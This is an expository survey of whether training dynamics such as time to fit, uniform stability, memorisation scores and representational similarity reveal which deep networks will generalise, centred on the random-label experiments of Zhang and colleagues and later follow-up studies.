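# Can training-time behaviour reveal which deep networks will generalise?

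## What it means for a network to fit, memorise and generalise

A neural network is a function that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". A deep network arranges its weights in many layers and often has millions of them. In supervised learning, the setting of most research on this topic, people collect examples whose correct outputs (labels) they already know. An algorithm then fits the network to these examples by adjusting the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. The goal is for the network to generalise, which means giving correct outputs on inputs that nobody has labelled yet. A network can fit its examples without generalising, and since about 2015 researchers have looked for signs in the training process that distinguish networks that generalise from those that don't.

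### Training and testing

Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores how wrong the network is on one example, and the training loss is the average of those scores over all $n$ training examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise it fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, and then does the same again from the new position. Averaging over every example at every step is slow, so in practice each step uses a small random batch. Florindo and Misturini (2026), in *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks*, write the update as

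$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \,\nabla \tilde f_k(w_k),$$

where $w_k$ stands for all the weights after $k$ steps, $\tilde f_k$ is the average loss on the current batch, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the training data: with 50,000 images and batches of 100, it takes 500 steps. The time to fit is the number of steps or epochs that a network needs to reach some stated training loss or accuracy.

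The training loss is a poor guide to performance on new data, because the weights were chosen to make it small. Researchers therefore usually hold some labelled examples back from training and measure the error on those. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that this works because, once the network is fixed, its error on a held-out test set is an average over a random sample and so estimates the error on the whole source of that sample. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. All of this assumes that the test and training examples come from the same source.

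Deep networks so often have zero training error that nearly all the information about their performance is in the gap between training and test error. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network of the Inception type and a plainer network with three hidden layers both reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images under the same regularisation. The Inception network scored 86 per cent on the test images, and the plainer network scored 53 per cent.

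### Eight labelled strings

A toy example shows why perfect training accuracy leaves so much undetermined. Sixteen strings of five binary digits have the same first and last digit. Eight of them will serve as training data: 00010, 00110, 01000 and 01110 have the label 0, while 10001, 10111, 11011 and 11101 have the label 1.

Two different programs can label all eight training strings correctly, giving both a training accuracy of 100 per cent. One is a lookup table, which stores the eight strings with their labels and returns 0 for any other string. The other is a rule that returns the first digit. On the remaining eight strings, whose labels also equal their first digits, the rule gets all eight right, while the table gets only four because it returns 0 every time and half of the labels are 0.

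The two programs give identical outputs on the eight training strings, so any number computed from those outputs alone, including training accuracy, is the same for both. Telling them apart requires trying new strings, looking inside the programs, or knowing something about how they were produced.

A table that stores its training examples can still generalise. If, for a string it does not contain, the table returns the label of the stored string that differs in the fewest digits, it gets all eight new strings right, using only the same eight examples and a measure of distance. This is the nearest-neighbour method. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* makes the same point at full scale with this method, which always has zero training error and whose predictions, under mild conditions, approach the best possible ones as the data grow. The plain table fails because nothing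 it stores has any bearing on other strings. Memorisation therefore means fitting training labels without a rule that predicts the labels of new examples, and the nearest-neighbour table has such a rule in its measure of distance.

### Memorising some examples and generalising on others

That definition applies most cleanly to one example at a time. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made it exact. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and its $i$-th example, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

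$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is the chance that a network $h$ trained on all the data gets the example right, and the second is the same chance when the example is left out of training. A score near 1 marks a label that the network fits but would be unlikely to predict from the rest of the data. In the toy case, the plain lookup table returns 0 for 10001 when that string is deleted from it, which is wrong, so the string scores 1. The table also returns 0 for 00010 when that string is deleted, which is correct, so the string scores 0. The average over the eight strings is one half, and so is the table's generalisation gap. Feldman shows that average memorisation equals the generalisation gap in expectation over datasets.

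Feldman's main argument is that less memorisation does not always make a better network. Photographs of birds cover many species, angles and backgrounds, with a few common and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose that exactly one training photograph shows a certain kind of bird, and that the other photographs give no clue to its label. Memorising the label will improve accuracy on later pictures if about one picture in $n$ shows that kind, but will gain almost nothing if the photograph is an outlier. A single example is not enough to tell which is true, so an algorithm has to memorise in both cases to achieve the lowest error. In one worked case, with 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow a standard long-tailed law, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their kind, and failing to fit them adds roughly 7 percentage points of error.

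The argument depends on how long the tail is, which Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Retraining a network once for every deleted example would take millions of runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70 per cent subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those that were not. About 32 per cent of the training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. That margin is modest, and the memorised images included mislabelled ones as well as rare but valid ones. Still, if memorised examples did not help networks generalise, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones did.

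Experiments with deliberately wrong labels separate memorisation from generalisation more sharply, because the experimenter knows which labels only memorisation can fit. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number as hours do on a clock. They used half of all possible sums for training and replaced 35 per cent of the training answers with random ones. Without regularisation (any technique that discourages complicated fits), the network reproduced the wrong answers and also scored close to 100 per cent on unseen sums. Neurons whose weights followed a regular wave carried out the addition. When the experimenters deleted the other neurons, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but still added correctly.

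With enough weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the weights, the same network did not fit the wrong answers. Its training accuracy levelled off near 65 per cent while its test accuracy was 100 per cent, so the generalisation gap was negative. At very high levels of corruption, or with too few sums to learn from, the networks fitted all the training data but did no better than guessing on new sums. Networks with perfect training accuracy therefore generalised perfectly in one case and not at all in another.

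Language models behave similarly. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on sums that included errors such as 3012+2473=7143 ended up reproducing the errors and solving new sums almost perfectly. Early in training they gave correct answers even to the mislabelled sums (5485 in this example), and only later did they memorise the errors. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports arithmetic networks that fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones, with most of the improvement on test data coming later. Any attempt to predict generalisation from the order of events during training has to account for both results.

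The older view that "generalization begins where memorization ends" holds for some models. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analysed learners whose training labels mostly follow a rule but include a fraction assigned at random. A linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, cannot both learn the rule and memorise the random labels well at any setting of its regularisation. Larger models can do both, depending on how they represent their inputs. Farné and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on real images, with cats and dogs labelled correctly and 1,228 automobiles labelled by coin toss. They then froze everything but the final linear layer and refitted that layer at many strengths of regularisation. The version with the lowest error on new cats and dogs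 still gave every automobile its assigned label. When they did the same with a network whose earlier layers were random and untrained, the version that was best on cats and dogs gave the wrong label for a substantial share of the automobiles.

### Where the evidence can come from

Held-out data are the most direct evidence about generalisation. A final-network measure is a quantity computed from the trained network, such as the overall size of its weights or the flatness of the loss around them (how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly). A training-time signal is a quantity computed during training from the training data, the gradients or the weights. Two such signals are the time to fit and gradient agreement, which is the degree to which different examples push the weights in the same direction. Many practitioners also track the error on held-out data after every epoch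 and stop training when it no longer falls. This error is held-out evidence, even though it is measured during training.

Florindo and Misturini derive a training-time signal from how much each weight changes from one epoch to the next. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to these changes and use its exponent, which describes how common unusually large changes are. To test whether ranking networks by this exponent also ranks them by generalisation gap, they use Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On CIFAR-10 the coefficient was 0.680, compared with 0.613 for the best of the older measures they tested, which was based on flatness. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, an older measure did slightly better, at 0.676 to 0.672.

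### Why not just use a test set?

Someone with plenty of labelled data from the right source should usually measure how well a network generalises by testing it on held-out data. One reason to want another method is that labelled data can be scarce. A study of a rare disease may have a few hundred patients, and every one held back for testing is one fewer to learn from. Cross-validation, which trains several times and holds out a different part of the data each time, eases the problem but multiplies the computation. Reusing a test set also makes it less reliable. Dive into Deep Learning warns that people who keep choosing between networks by their test scores can overfit the test set and have no unused data left to reveal it.

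Large training runs are expensive, so an early estimate of the eventual error could also help an engineer decide whether to stop or change course. *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) gives a procedure that computes the next weights and estimates the current test error at each step of gradient descent. Its intended uses are early stopping and tuning.

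The need is more pressing when the evaluation distribution, the source of the examples on which the network will be judged, differs from the source of the held-out data. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 48 small networks on biology problems and compared how the networks in each pool ranked on held-out data and after a realistic shift. The two rankings still agreed fairly well on tasks about molecular properties, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.77. On a protein task where every variant in deployment was fitter than any in training, the correlation was −0.10, so held-out data were useless for choosing a network.

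Nagarsekar and colleagues computed a measure from the final networks' internal activity on training examples. It tracked the generalisation gap on most tasks, but adding it to the held-out score made selection on that protein task significantly worse. This is partly because the loss in deployment is the training loss plus the gap, so a network with a small gap can still be bad if it fitted the training data poorly. On another protein task, the measure favoured networks that had collapsed to a nearly constant output. These results concern a final-network measure, but a training-time signal that predicts only the gap would have the same limitation.

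The remaining motive is to explain why some networks generalise, since a test score measures only how often a network is right. Zhang and colleagues began their paper by asking what distinguishes networks that generalise well from those that don't, and suggested that a satisfying answer would make networks more interpretable and easier to design.

### Three questions

"Can training reveal generalisation?" is really three questions, and evidence on one may be worth little for another.

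1. Can a signal tell runs on real labels from runs on random ones?
2. Can it rank networks trained on the same real data?
3. Can it tell which of several rules that fit the data the network has learned?

The contrast in question 1 is very large. A random-label run keeps the real inputs but replaces their labels at random, so the network can fit them only by memorising, and its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 10 per cent, which is chance. Question 2 is usually about much smaller differences. The Inception networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on real labels, with and without various kinds of regularisation, mostly had test accuracies between 82 and 89 per cent. A signal could separate every real-label run from every random-label run and still be too coarse to rank these networks.

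Question 3 is a different kind of question, and the toy case illustrates it. The rule "return the last digit" fits the eight training strings as well as "return the first digit" does. It also gets the eight new strings right, because the first and last digits agree in all of them. On a string such as 01101, the two rules give opposite answers. Both generalise perfectly by the usual standard, and no test set from the original source, however large, can distinguish them. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same is often true of real networks, which can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently in new circumstances. The paper concludes that standard testing cannot give adequate assurance of safety for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

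## 2015 to 2017: the random-label test

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that a model trained for few enough steps of stochastic gradient descent (which uses a random example or small batch at each step) will have a small generalisation gap, however many weights it has. They took this as a reason to prefer networks that fit their data quickly. A year later, Hardt and Recht joined Zhang and colleagues in an experiment that seriously challenged this idea. They trained networks on random labels, and the networks fitted them in at most a few times as many steps as they took to fit the true labels.

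### Why a short run limits the influence of each example

The proof compares two runs. Take a training set $S$ of $n$ examples and a second set $S'$ that differs from it in a single example. Train one network on each, with the same starting weights and the same random draws. If the two networks always end up with nearly the same loss on every possible example, the training algorithm is uniformly stable. Formally, an algorithm $A$ is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair of training sets,

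$$\sup_z \; \mathbb{E}_A\big[f(A(S);z) - f(A(S');z)\big] \le \epsilon,$$

where $f(w;z)$ is the loss on example $z$ of a network with weights $w$, the expectation averages over the algorithm's randomness, and the supremum picks out the worst example.

A stable algorithm has a small generalisation gap because the only difference between a training example and a new example from the same source is that the network has trained on the first. Swapping them in the training set changes the loss on either by at most $\epsilon$, so the expected gap is also at most $\epsilon$. Feldman's memorisation score is based on a similar comparison between training with and without one example, but it applies to a particular dataset and its labels, whereas uniform stability covers the worst case over all datasets.

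The number of steps matters because each step is another chance to draw the one example on which the two runs differ. If the algorithm draws one example at a time, that chance is $1/n$. When it happens, the two networks may move in opposite directions. If no gradient is longer than $L$, a step of size $\eta_t$ can then increase the distance between their weights by at most $2\eta_t L$. At all other steps the two networks see the same example. When the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl) and the steps are small enough, those shared steps never push the weights apart. Adding up the expected growth over $T$ steps, and multiplying by $L$ to turn a distance between weights into a difference in loss, gives

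$$\epsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With a constant step size $\eta$, this ceiling rises by $2\eta L^2$ with each pass through the data, so it is a tenth as high for a model that fits in 10 epochs as for one that needs 100.

Deep networks don't have convex losses. A shared step can then drive apart two sets of weights that already differ, multiplying the distance by up to $1+\beta\eta_t$, where $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. Over many steps this compounds. Hardt and colleagues kept it under control in two ways. The chance of meeting the odd example within the first $m$ steps is at most $m/n$, and until then the two runs are identical, which they called a "burn-in period". They also assumed that the step size at step $t$ is at most $c/t$ for some constant $c$, so that the steps are already small when the runs part. For a loss between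 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the result is

$$\epsilon \lesssim \frac{T^{\,1-1/(\beta c+1)}}{n}.$$

The formula's usefulness depends heavily on $\beta c$. Making 100 passes through 50,000 examples, one example at a time, takes five million steps. For that many steps, the formula gives about 0.045 if $\beta c = 1$ and about 21 if $\beta c = 9$. The larger value places no constraint on a loss that cannot exceed 1.

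The assumption about step sizes is also severe. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) measures training time by the sum of the step sizes and notes that if step $t$ has size $c/t$, then $T$ steps add up to only about $c \ln T$, or roughly $15c$ for five million steps. Its stability bound for non-convex losses does not make this assumption, but it grows exponentially with training time in the worst case.

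Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks on data that differed in one example, using three image collections and a language-modelling task. The distance between the two sets of weights grew less than in proportion to the number of training steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and it tended to move with the generalisation gap. When they placed the differing example at the start of training, the weights could diverge much faster, as the burn-in argument predicts. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap. The mechanism in the proof therefore seems to operate in deep networks, though the bound greatly overstates the size of its effect.

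Hardt and colleagues also suggested training with many different settings and keeping the model that reaches a low training error soonest. Their theorem doesn't show that this would correctly rank networks trained on the same real data, because it gives only an upper bound on the generalisation gap. A slower run has a higher bound but may still have a small gap. They recognised this, and left open whether models that take long to train must generalise less well.

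The theorem implies that a network cannot fit random labels within the number of steps for which the bound is small, because a network that has fitted them has about the largest generalisation gap possible. Either random labels take much longer to fit, or the bound is too loose to constrain networks trained in the ordinary way.

### Six versions of the same data

Zhang and colleagues trained five networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Two were small Inception networks, one with and one without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals in each layer. The third was a small version of AlexNet, an earlier convolutional network, and the other two were plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or at least 24 for every training image. The learning rate started at 0.1 for the Inception network and 0.01 for AlexNet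 and the plain networks, and fell by 5 per cent after each epoch. They kept these settings the same while changing the data, which came in six versions:

- **True labels:** the original dataset.
- **Partially corrupted labels:** each label has a probability $p$ of giving way to a class drawn at random.
- **Random labels:** every label is random.
- **Shuffled pixels:** one fixed rearrangement of the pixels applies to every image, in training and test data alike.
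- **Random pixels:** every image has its own rearrangement.
- **Gaussian:** random noise, with the mean and variance of the real images, takes the place of the pictures.

The important comparison is between true and random labels, because the images, network and algorithm are the same in both. Without regularisation, the results in per cent were as follows.

| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
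|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception, no batch normalisation | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Final training accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a random-label run from a real one. This was nearly true on ImageNet as well, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network trained without regularisation on random labels reached 95.20 per cent accuracy on the training images and 0.11 per cent on test images. With true labels, the same network reached 99.53 per cent in training and 59.80 per cent on test images. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned any settings for the random labels and thought that doing so might well raise training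 accuracy to 100 per cent.

Most of the networks could still fit random labels when regularised. With weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), the ImageNet network fitted 91.18 per cent of them. On CIFAR-10, the Inception and plain networks fitted them perfectly even with weight decay. AlexNet was an exception. With weight decay, it reached 100 per cent on true labels but failed to converge on random ones, so for that network and setting, training behaviour distinguished random labels from true ones.

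When the labels were only partially corrupted, the networks again fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the corruption probability $p$ approached 1. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks were learning whatever pattern remained in the data while memorising the corrupted labels.

### How much longer the random labels took

Zhang and colleagues had expected that, because random labels leave nothing to learn, training on them would fail to converge or slow down substantially. Instead, the time to fit increased by a "small constant factor". The Inception network's training loss took longer to start falling on random labels, but then fell quickly. They explained the delay by the fact that the labels at first have no relation to the network's outputs, so the errors and gradients are large. Because the random labels stay the same in every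 epoch, the network begins to fit them after several passes.

The paper plots relative time to fit against the share of corrupted labels but gives no number for the slowdown in its text. The slowdown rises with corruption, and readers have estimated its size at the highest level. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), a retrospective by LawrenceC on the forum LessWrong, gives a range of 1.5 to 3.5 times. Jason Hartford's slides on Zhang and colleagues for a university reading group give three times. Tutorial slides by Loweimi describe a slowdown that increases with the number of weights but also depends on architecture. I expect architecture to matter more, since the largest of the CIFAR-10 networks had less than 1.5 times as many weights as the smallest.

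These figures are rough. Zhang and colleagues published the curves without error bars, so the plot does not show how much the factor would vary between repeated runs. The falling learning rate also affects the comparison. After 20 epochs it is down to 36 per cent of its starting value, so a late epoch moves the weights less than an early one, and a run that needs more epochs is slowed further. If a network fits true labels in 10 epochs and random labels in 30, the ratio is three in epochs but only about two in the sum of the step sizes, which is the quantity in the convex bound of Hardt and colleagues. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the comparison at a constant learning rate because a schedule "might conflate the results".

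Time to fit also depends on the inputs. The networks began to converge sooner on Gaussian noise than on real images with random labels, even though noise contains no information about the labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are further apart than photographs of similar things, which makes it easier to fit arbitrary labels to them. A run on noise could therefore look more promising than a random-label run while having just as little chance of generalising. Fitting speed is informative about labels only when the images, network and training settings are held fixed.

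Later papers sometimes omitted the slowdown. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) cites the experiments as evidence that networks fit noise without "substantially longer training time". Enough measurements had accumulated by 2020 for *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* to list training time among the known differences between real and random labels.

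### Why uniform stability misses the difference

Uniform stability requires a single $\epsilon$ to hold for every possible dataset, including those with random labels. This $\epsilon$ must be at least as large as any expected generalisation gap the algorithm produces. On random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of 90.22 percentage points, so $\epsilon$ is about 0.90 or more for that network, algorithm and number of steps (taking the error rate as the loss). The same $\epsilon$ applies to a run of equal length on true labels, where the gap was only 14.25 points.

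Zhang and colleagues concluded that uniform stability is too weak to distinguish the two runs, and that neural networks are not uniformly stable over many passes through the data. They called the earlier non-convex analysis "rather pessimistic" because it allowed only a few passes. That analysis requires the learning rate to stay below $c/t$, and at 500 steps per epoch, their Inception schedule does so only if $c$ is about 360. Unless $\beta$ is very small, the exponent of $T$ is then close to 1, and the bound stops being informative after about one pass, even before counting the constants.

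The theory of Hardt and colleagues can distinguish the runs only by their lengths. The network on true labels can stop sooner, and a shorter run has a lower ceiling on its generalisation gap. But random labels slow training by only 1.5 to 3.5 times, which limits the difference. If the ceiling grew in proportion to the number of steps and had to be at least 0.90 for a random-label run three times as long, it would be at least 0.30 for the true-label run, about twice the actual gap. The retrospective's description of the stability results as "necessarily vacuous" here is right for runs of equal length but goes slightly too far for runs that stop when they have fitted their data.

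The older measures of complexity fared no better. Rademacher complexity, one of the standard ones, gives each training input $x_i$ a label $s_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss. It is the average, over all possible tosses, of

$$\max_{h}\;\frac{s_1h(x_1)+\dots+s_nh(x_n)}{n},$$

where $h$ ranges over the set of functions that the network can represent. It measures how well the best function in the set can match random labels, which is very nearly what the experiment tested. Networks that fit random labels perfectly should score close to the maximum of 1, and a generalisation bound based on that score allows any gap at all.

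Theorists still use stability, mostly in weaker forms or restricted settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says that uniform stability can be too strong for large non-convex models and that much current work uses weaker or data-dependent versions. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) describes stability guarantees for sufficiently wide networks. Many of these guarantees require smooth activation functions (the functions that units apply to their inputs), which excludes the common ReLU because it has a kink at zero. The 2025 work on gradient flow avoids the exponential bound by combining stability with a data-dependent Rademacher complexity.

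The convex result may not hold when the computer rounds the weights to limited precision during training, a case studied in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026). Even if the loss is convex and smooth, rounding can push two nearby sets of weights apart when both are updated on the same example, and the instability can then grow with the square of the number of steps.

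### Does easy training have nothing to do with generalisation?

In the random-label runs, optimisation stayed easy even though the resulting networks could not generalise. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the reasons optimisation is easy must differ from the true cause of generalisation.

If "easy" means reaching zero training error in a practical number of steps, the inference is sound. A network's size is plausibly one thing that makes training easy in this sense. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can represent any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. For their CIFAR-10 images that comes to about 102,000 weights, and their networks had more than ten times as many. This spare capacity is the same whether the labels are real or random, so it cannot explain the difference in test accuracy.

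But the networks took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to fit random labels as true ones. The reason for this difference could also explain why a network trained on true labels can predict new ones. Photographs of cats have features in common, so a training step that improves the output on one cat may improve it on others, including cats outside the training set. Random labels remove that advantage. The 2016 experiments neither tested this explanation nor ruled it out.

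In 2021 the same researchers republished the paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. It concludes, more carefully, that what drives generalisation "cannot be identical" to what makes optimisation easy, though the two could still overlap. It also turns the experiment into a general test: a proposed measure of generalisation cannot be a good one if it comes out the same on natural and randomised data.

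Training accuracy fails this test, and time to fit passes it, though by a modest margin. Using time to fit requires a baseline, because 30 epochs can be judged fast or slow only against the time the same network takes to fit the same images with random labels. Passing the test also answers only the first of the three questions. All five networks in the table fitted the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies ranged from 51 to 86 per cent. The paper plots only relative times, so it doesn't show whether the networks that fitted soonest also generalised best, as Hardt and colleagues had suggested they would.

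Opinions of the paper's importance differed from the start. It won a best-paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2017, while the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called its results "completely unsurprising" in the public discussion. In the retrospective, LawrenceC writes that the paper arguably killed classical deep learning theory, but admits that this is a bit of an exaggeration. LawrenceC's more exact claim is that no measure can explain generalisation if it depends only on the functions a network can learn and on properties of the algorithm that ignore the data. This claim does not cover time to fit, which depends on the labels. A few days later LawrenceC gave the field more credit in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, recommending the mathematical work on very wide networks to newcomers.

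The original introduction mentioned the hope of making networks more interpretable. The experiments did little towards this, because they measured losses and accuracies and did not examine what the networks computed. The 2021 introduction no longer mentions interpretability.

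## From 2017: how training on random labels does differ

Zhang and colleagues had found one difference between training on true labels and training on random ones, which was that networks fit random labels modestly more slowly. Within a year, Devansh Arpit and colleagues reported several more in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They defined memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, and checked whether networks trained on real data behave the same way. They used two kinds of noise: random labels on real images, and random inputs (Gaussian noise). Not every measurement covered both, which affects how much each one shows about labels.

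### Four measurements of the training process

If a network memorised its examples one at a time, no example should be harder than any other. To test this, Arpit and colleagues trained a plain network for one epoch, 100 times over, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. They measured an example's difficulty as the share of runs in which the network got it wrong. With real data, the network got many examples right in almost every run or almost none. With random inputs, the results closely followed a binomial distribution, as they would if every example had the same chance of being right. If that chance were one in ten, for instance, most examples would be right in 4 to 16 of the 100 runs. Random labels on real images gave much less variation than real data but more than chance would produce, so the network was probably still using patterns that the images share. *Let's Agree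 to Agree* (2019) reports a related result for real datasets, where different networks learn to classify the examples in a similar order.

Loss-sensitivity measures how much a single training example affects the whole run. For an example $x$, it is the average over training steps $t$ of

$$g_x^t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial x} \right\rVert_1,$$

where $L_t$ is the training loss after $t$ steps. A large value means that the loss would have changed a lot if the pixels of that one example had been slightly different during training. On 1,000 shrunken images of handwritten digits, a very small network was highly sensitive to only some of the examples. On random inputs it was sensitive to nearly all of them. This comparison changed the images, though, and not just the labels. Digits and noise still gave different results when every example had a class of its own, so that neither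 dataset had any rule connecting inputs to labels. The measure therefore responds at least partly to structure in the images, which a random-label run keeps.

The third measure, the critical sample ratio, estimates how complicated a network's decisions are. An input is critical if the network's answer can be changed by altering each pixel by at most a small amount $r$. The ratio is the share of inputs for which a search finds such a change. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was higher for convolutional networks trained on either kind of noise than for those trained on real data, and in all three cases it rose gradually before levelling off. When only some of the labels were random, accuracy on validation data (held-out examples used to monitor training) peaked before the network had fitted its training set. The ratio then climbed steeply as the network fitted the random labels. Arpit and colleagues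 measured the ratio on validation images, whose labels are not needed to compute it. On the training images, the ratio rises and then falls, because training keeps pushing the decision boundary away from examples the network already gets right.

The last measure was time to fit, the number of epochs until training accuracy reached 100 per cent. Replacing more of the inputs with noise increased this time. Using fewer units or more examples also increased it, but much more on noisy data than on real data.

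The contrast also depends on regularisation. Arpit and colleagues trained networks with many strengths of dropout, weight decay and other regularisers. Dropout was best at limiting training accuracy on random labels without much reducing validation accuracy on true ones, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to change the network's prediction. With strong enough dropout, training accuracy can therefore distinguish networks trained on random labels from those trained on true ones, which it could not do in most of the runs of Zhang and colleagues.

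### Networks trained on true labels end up more alike

Two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, or with the same information mixed differently among them, so matching them neuron by neuron reveals little. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, got round this with canonical correlation analysis. Given the outputs of two layers on the same images, the method finds a weighted sum of the neurons in one layer and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with those before. If the correlations are $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$, the distance between the layers is

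$$d = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i,$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for sums that account for more of the layer's activity.

They trained five networks on the true labels of CIFAR-10 and five on a single set of random labels. The early layers were as similar within one group as within the other. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike than those trained on random labels. The networks trained on random labels differed from one another as much as they differed from a network trained on true labels, even though all five had fitted the same random labels. Within each group, the networks' outputs agreed on the training images because the networks had fitted their labels, but on test images only the networks trained on true labels agreed.

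Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that canonical correlation cannot give meaningful similarities when a layer has more dimensions than there are data points. They also found it unreliable for matching layers between networks with different starting weights. The first problem probably does not affect this result, because Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's output over all positions in the image, so each layer had only as many dimensions as filters. The second problem is a reason to seek evidence from another method.

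Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared the outputs of different networks. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, searched for generated images that one network assigned most strongly to a given class, and showed these images to other networks. Networks trained on true labels gave nearly the same outputs, even when their architectures differed. When trained on random labels, two networks with the same architecture but different starting weights gave very different outputs. The outputs differed more as the share of random labels increased.

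These comparisons used only four or five networks per condition. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on each of three versions of CIFAR-10: true labels, random labels, and random pixels with the original labels. Each network outputs a probability for every class. If $p_m$ is the output of network $m$ on some image and $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ networks, their disagreement is

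$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Disagreement is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, and is greatest when each is certain but their choices are spread evenly over the classes. With true labels it stayed low on training and test images alike. With random labels, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on.

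This rules out the simple picture in which the networks memorise like nearest-neighbour tables with a shared measure of distance. Two such tables with the same examples would always agree on a new image, but the random-label networks, trained on the same examples and labels, gave answers that depended on their starting weights. On random pixels, their disagreement followed the level expected from 20 networks choosing classes at random with the same confidence. On real images with random labels it stayed below that level, so those answers were not quite independent.

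### Does noise take longer to fit in a larger dataset?

Gu and Tresp saw training on random labels start slowly and finish quickly, as Zhang and colleagues had, and called the slow part a "hunting stage". Across ten random initialisations, training followed similar paths on true labels but visibly different ones on random labels.

The evidence on how dataset size affects time to fit is less consistent. Arpit and colleagues found that noise takes more epochs to fit as the dataset grows, whereas Attri and Guth found that it takes fewer.

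Attri and Guth used subsets of CIFAR-10 from 3,125 images up to the full 50,000, with batches of 108 and a constant learning rate. They recorded $t_{95}$, the first epoch in which training accuracy reached 95 per cent, and summarised its dependence on the number of images $n$ by

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

The constant $a$ is the number of epochs that the formula approaches for very large datasets. It was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The constant $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. Each point comes from a single run, and Attri and Guth offer the formula as a description of their data, not a general law. With $b$ set to 75,000, the formula implies roughly the following.

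| Training data | Epochs, 3,125 images | Epochs, 50,000 images | Updates, 3,125 images | Updates, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 34 | 12 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Random labels | 59 | 36 | 1,700 | 16,800 |
| Random pixels | 53 | 31 | 1,500 | 14,300 |

On the full dataset, training on random labels takes about three times as many epochs as training on true ones, in line with the estimates for Zhang and colleagues' experiments. On the smallest subset, it takes only about 1.7 times as many.

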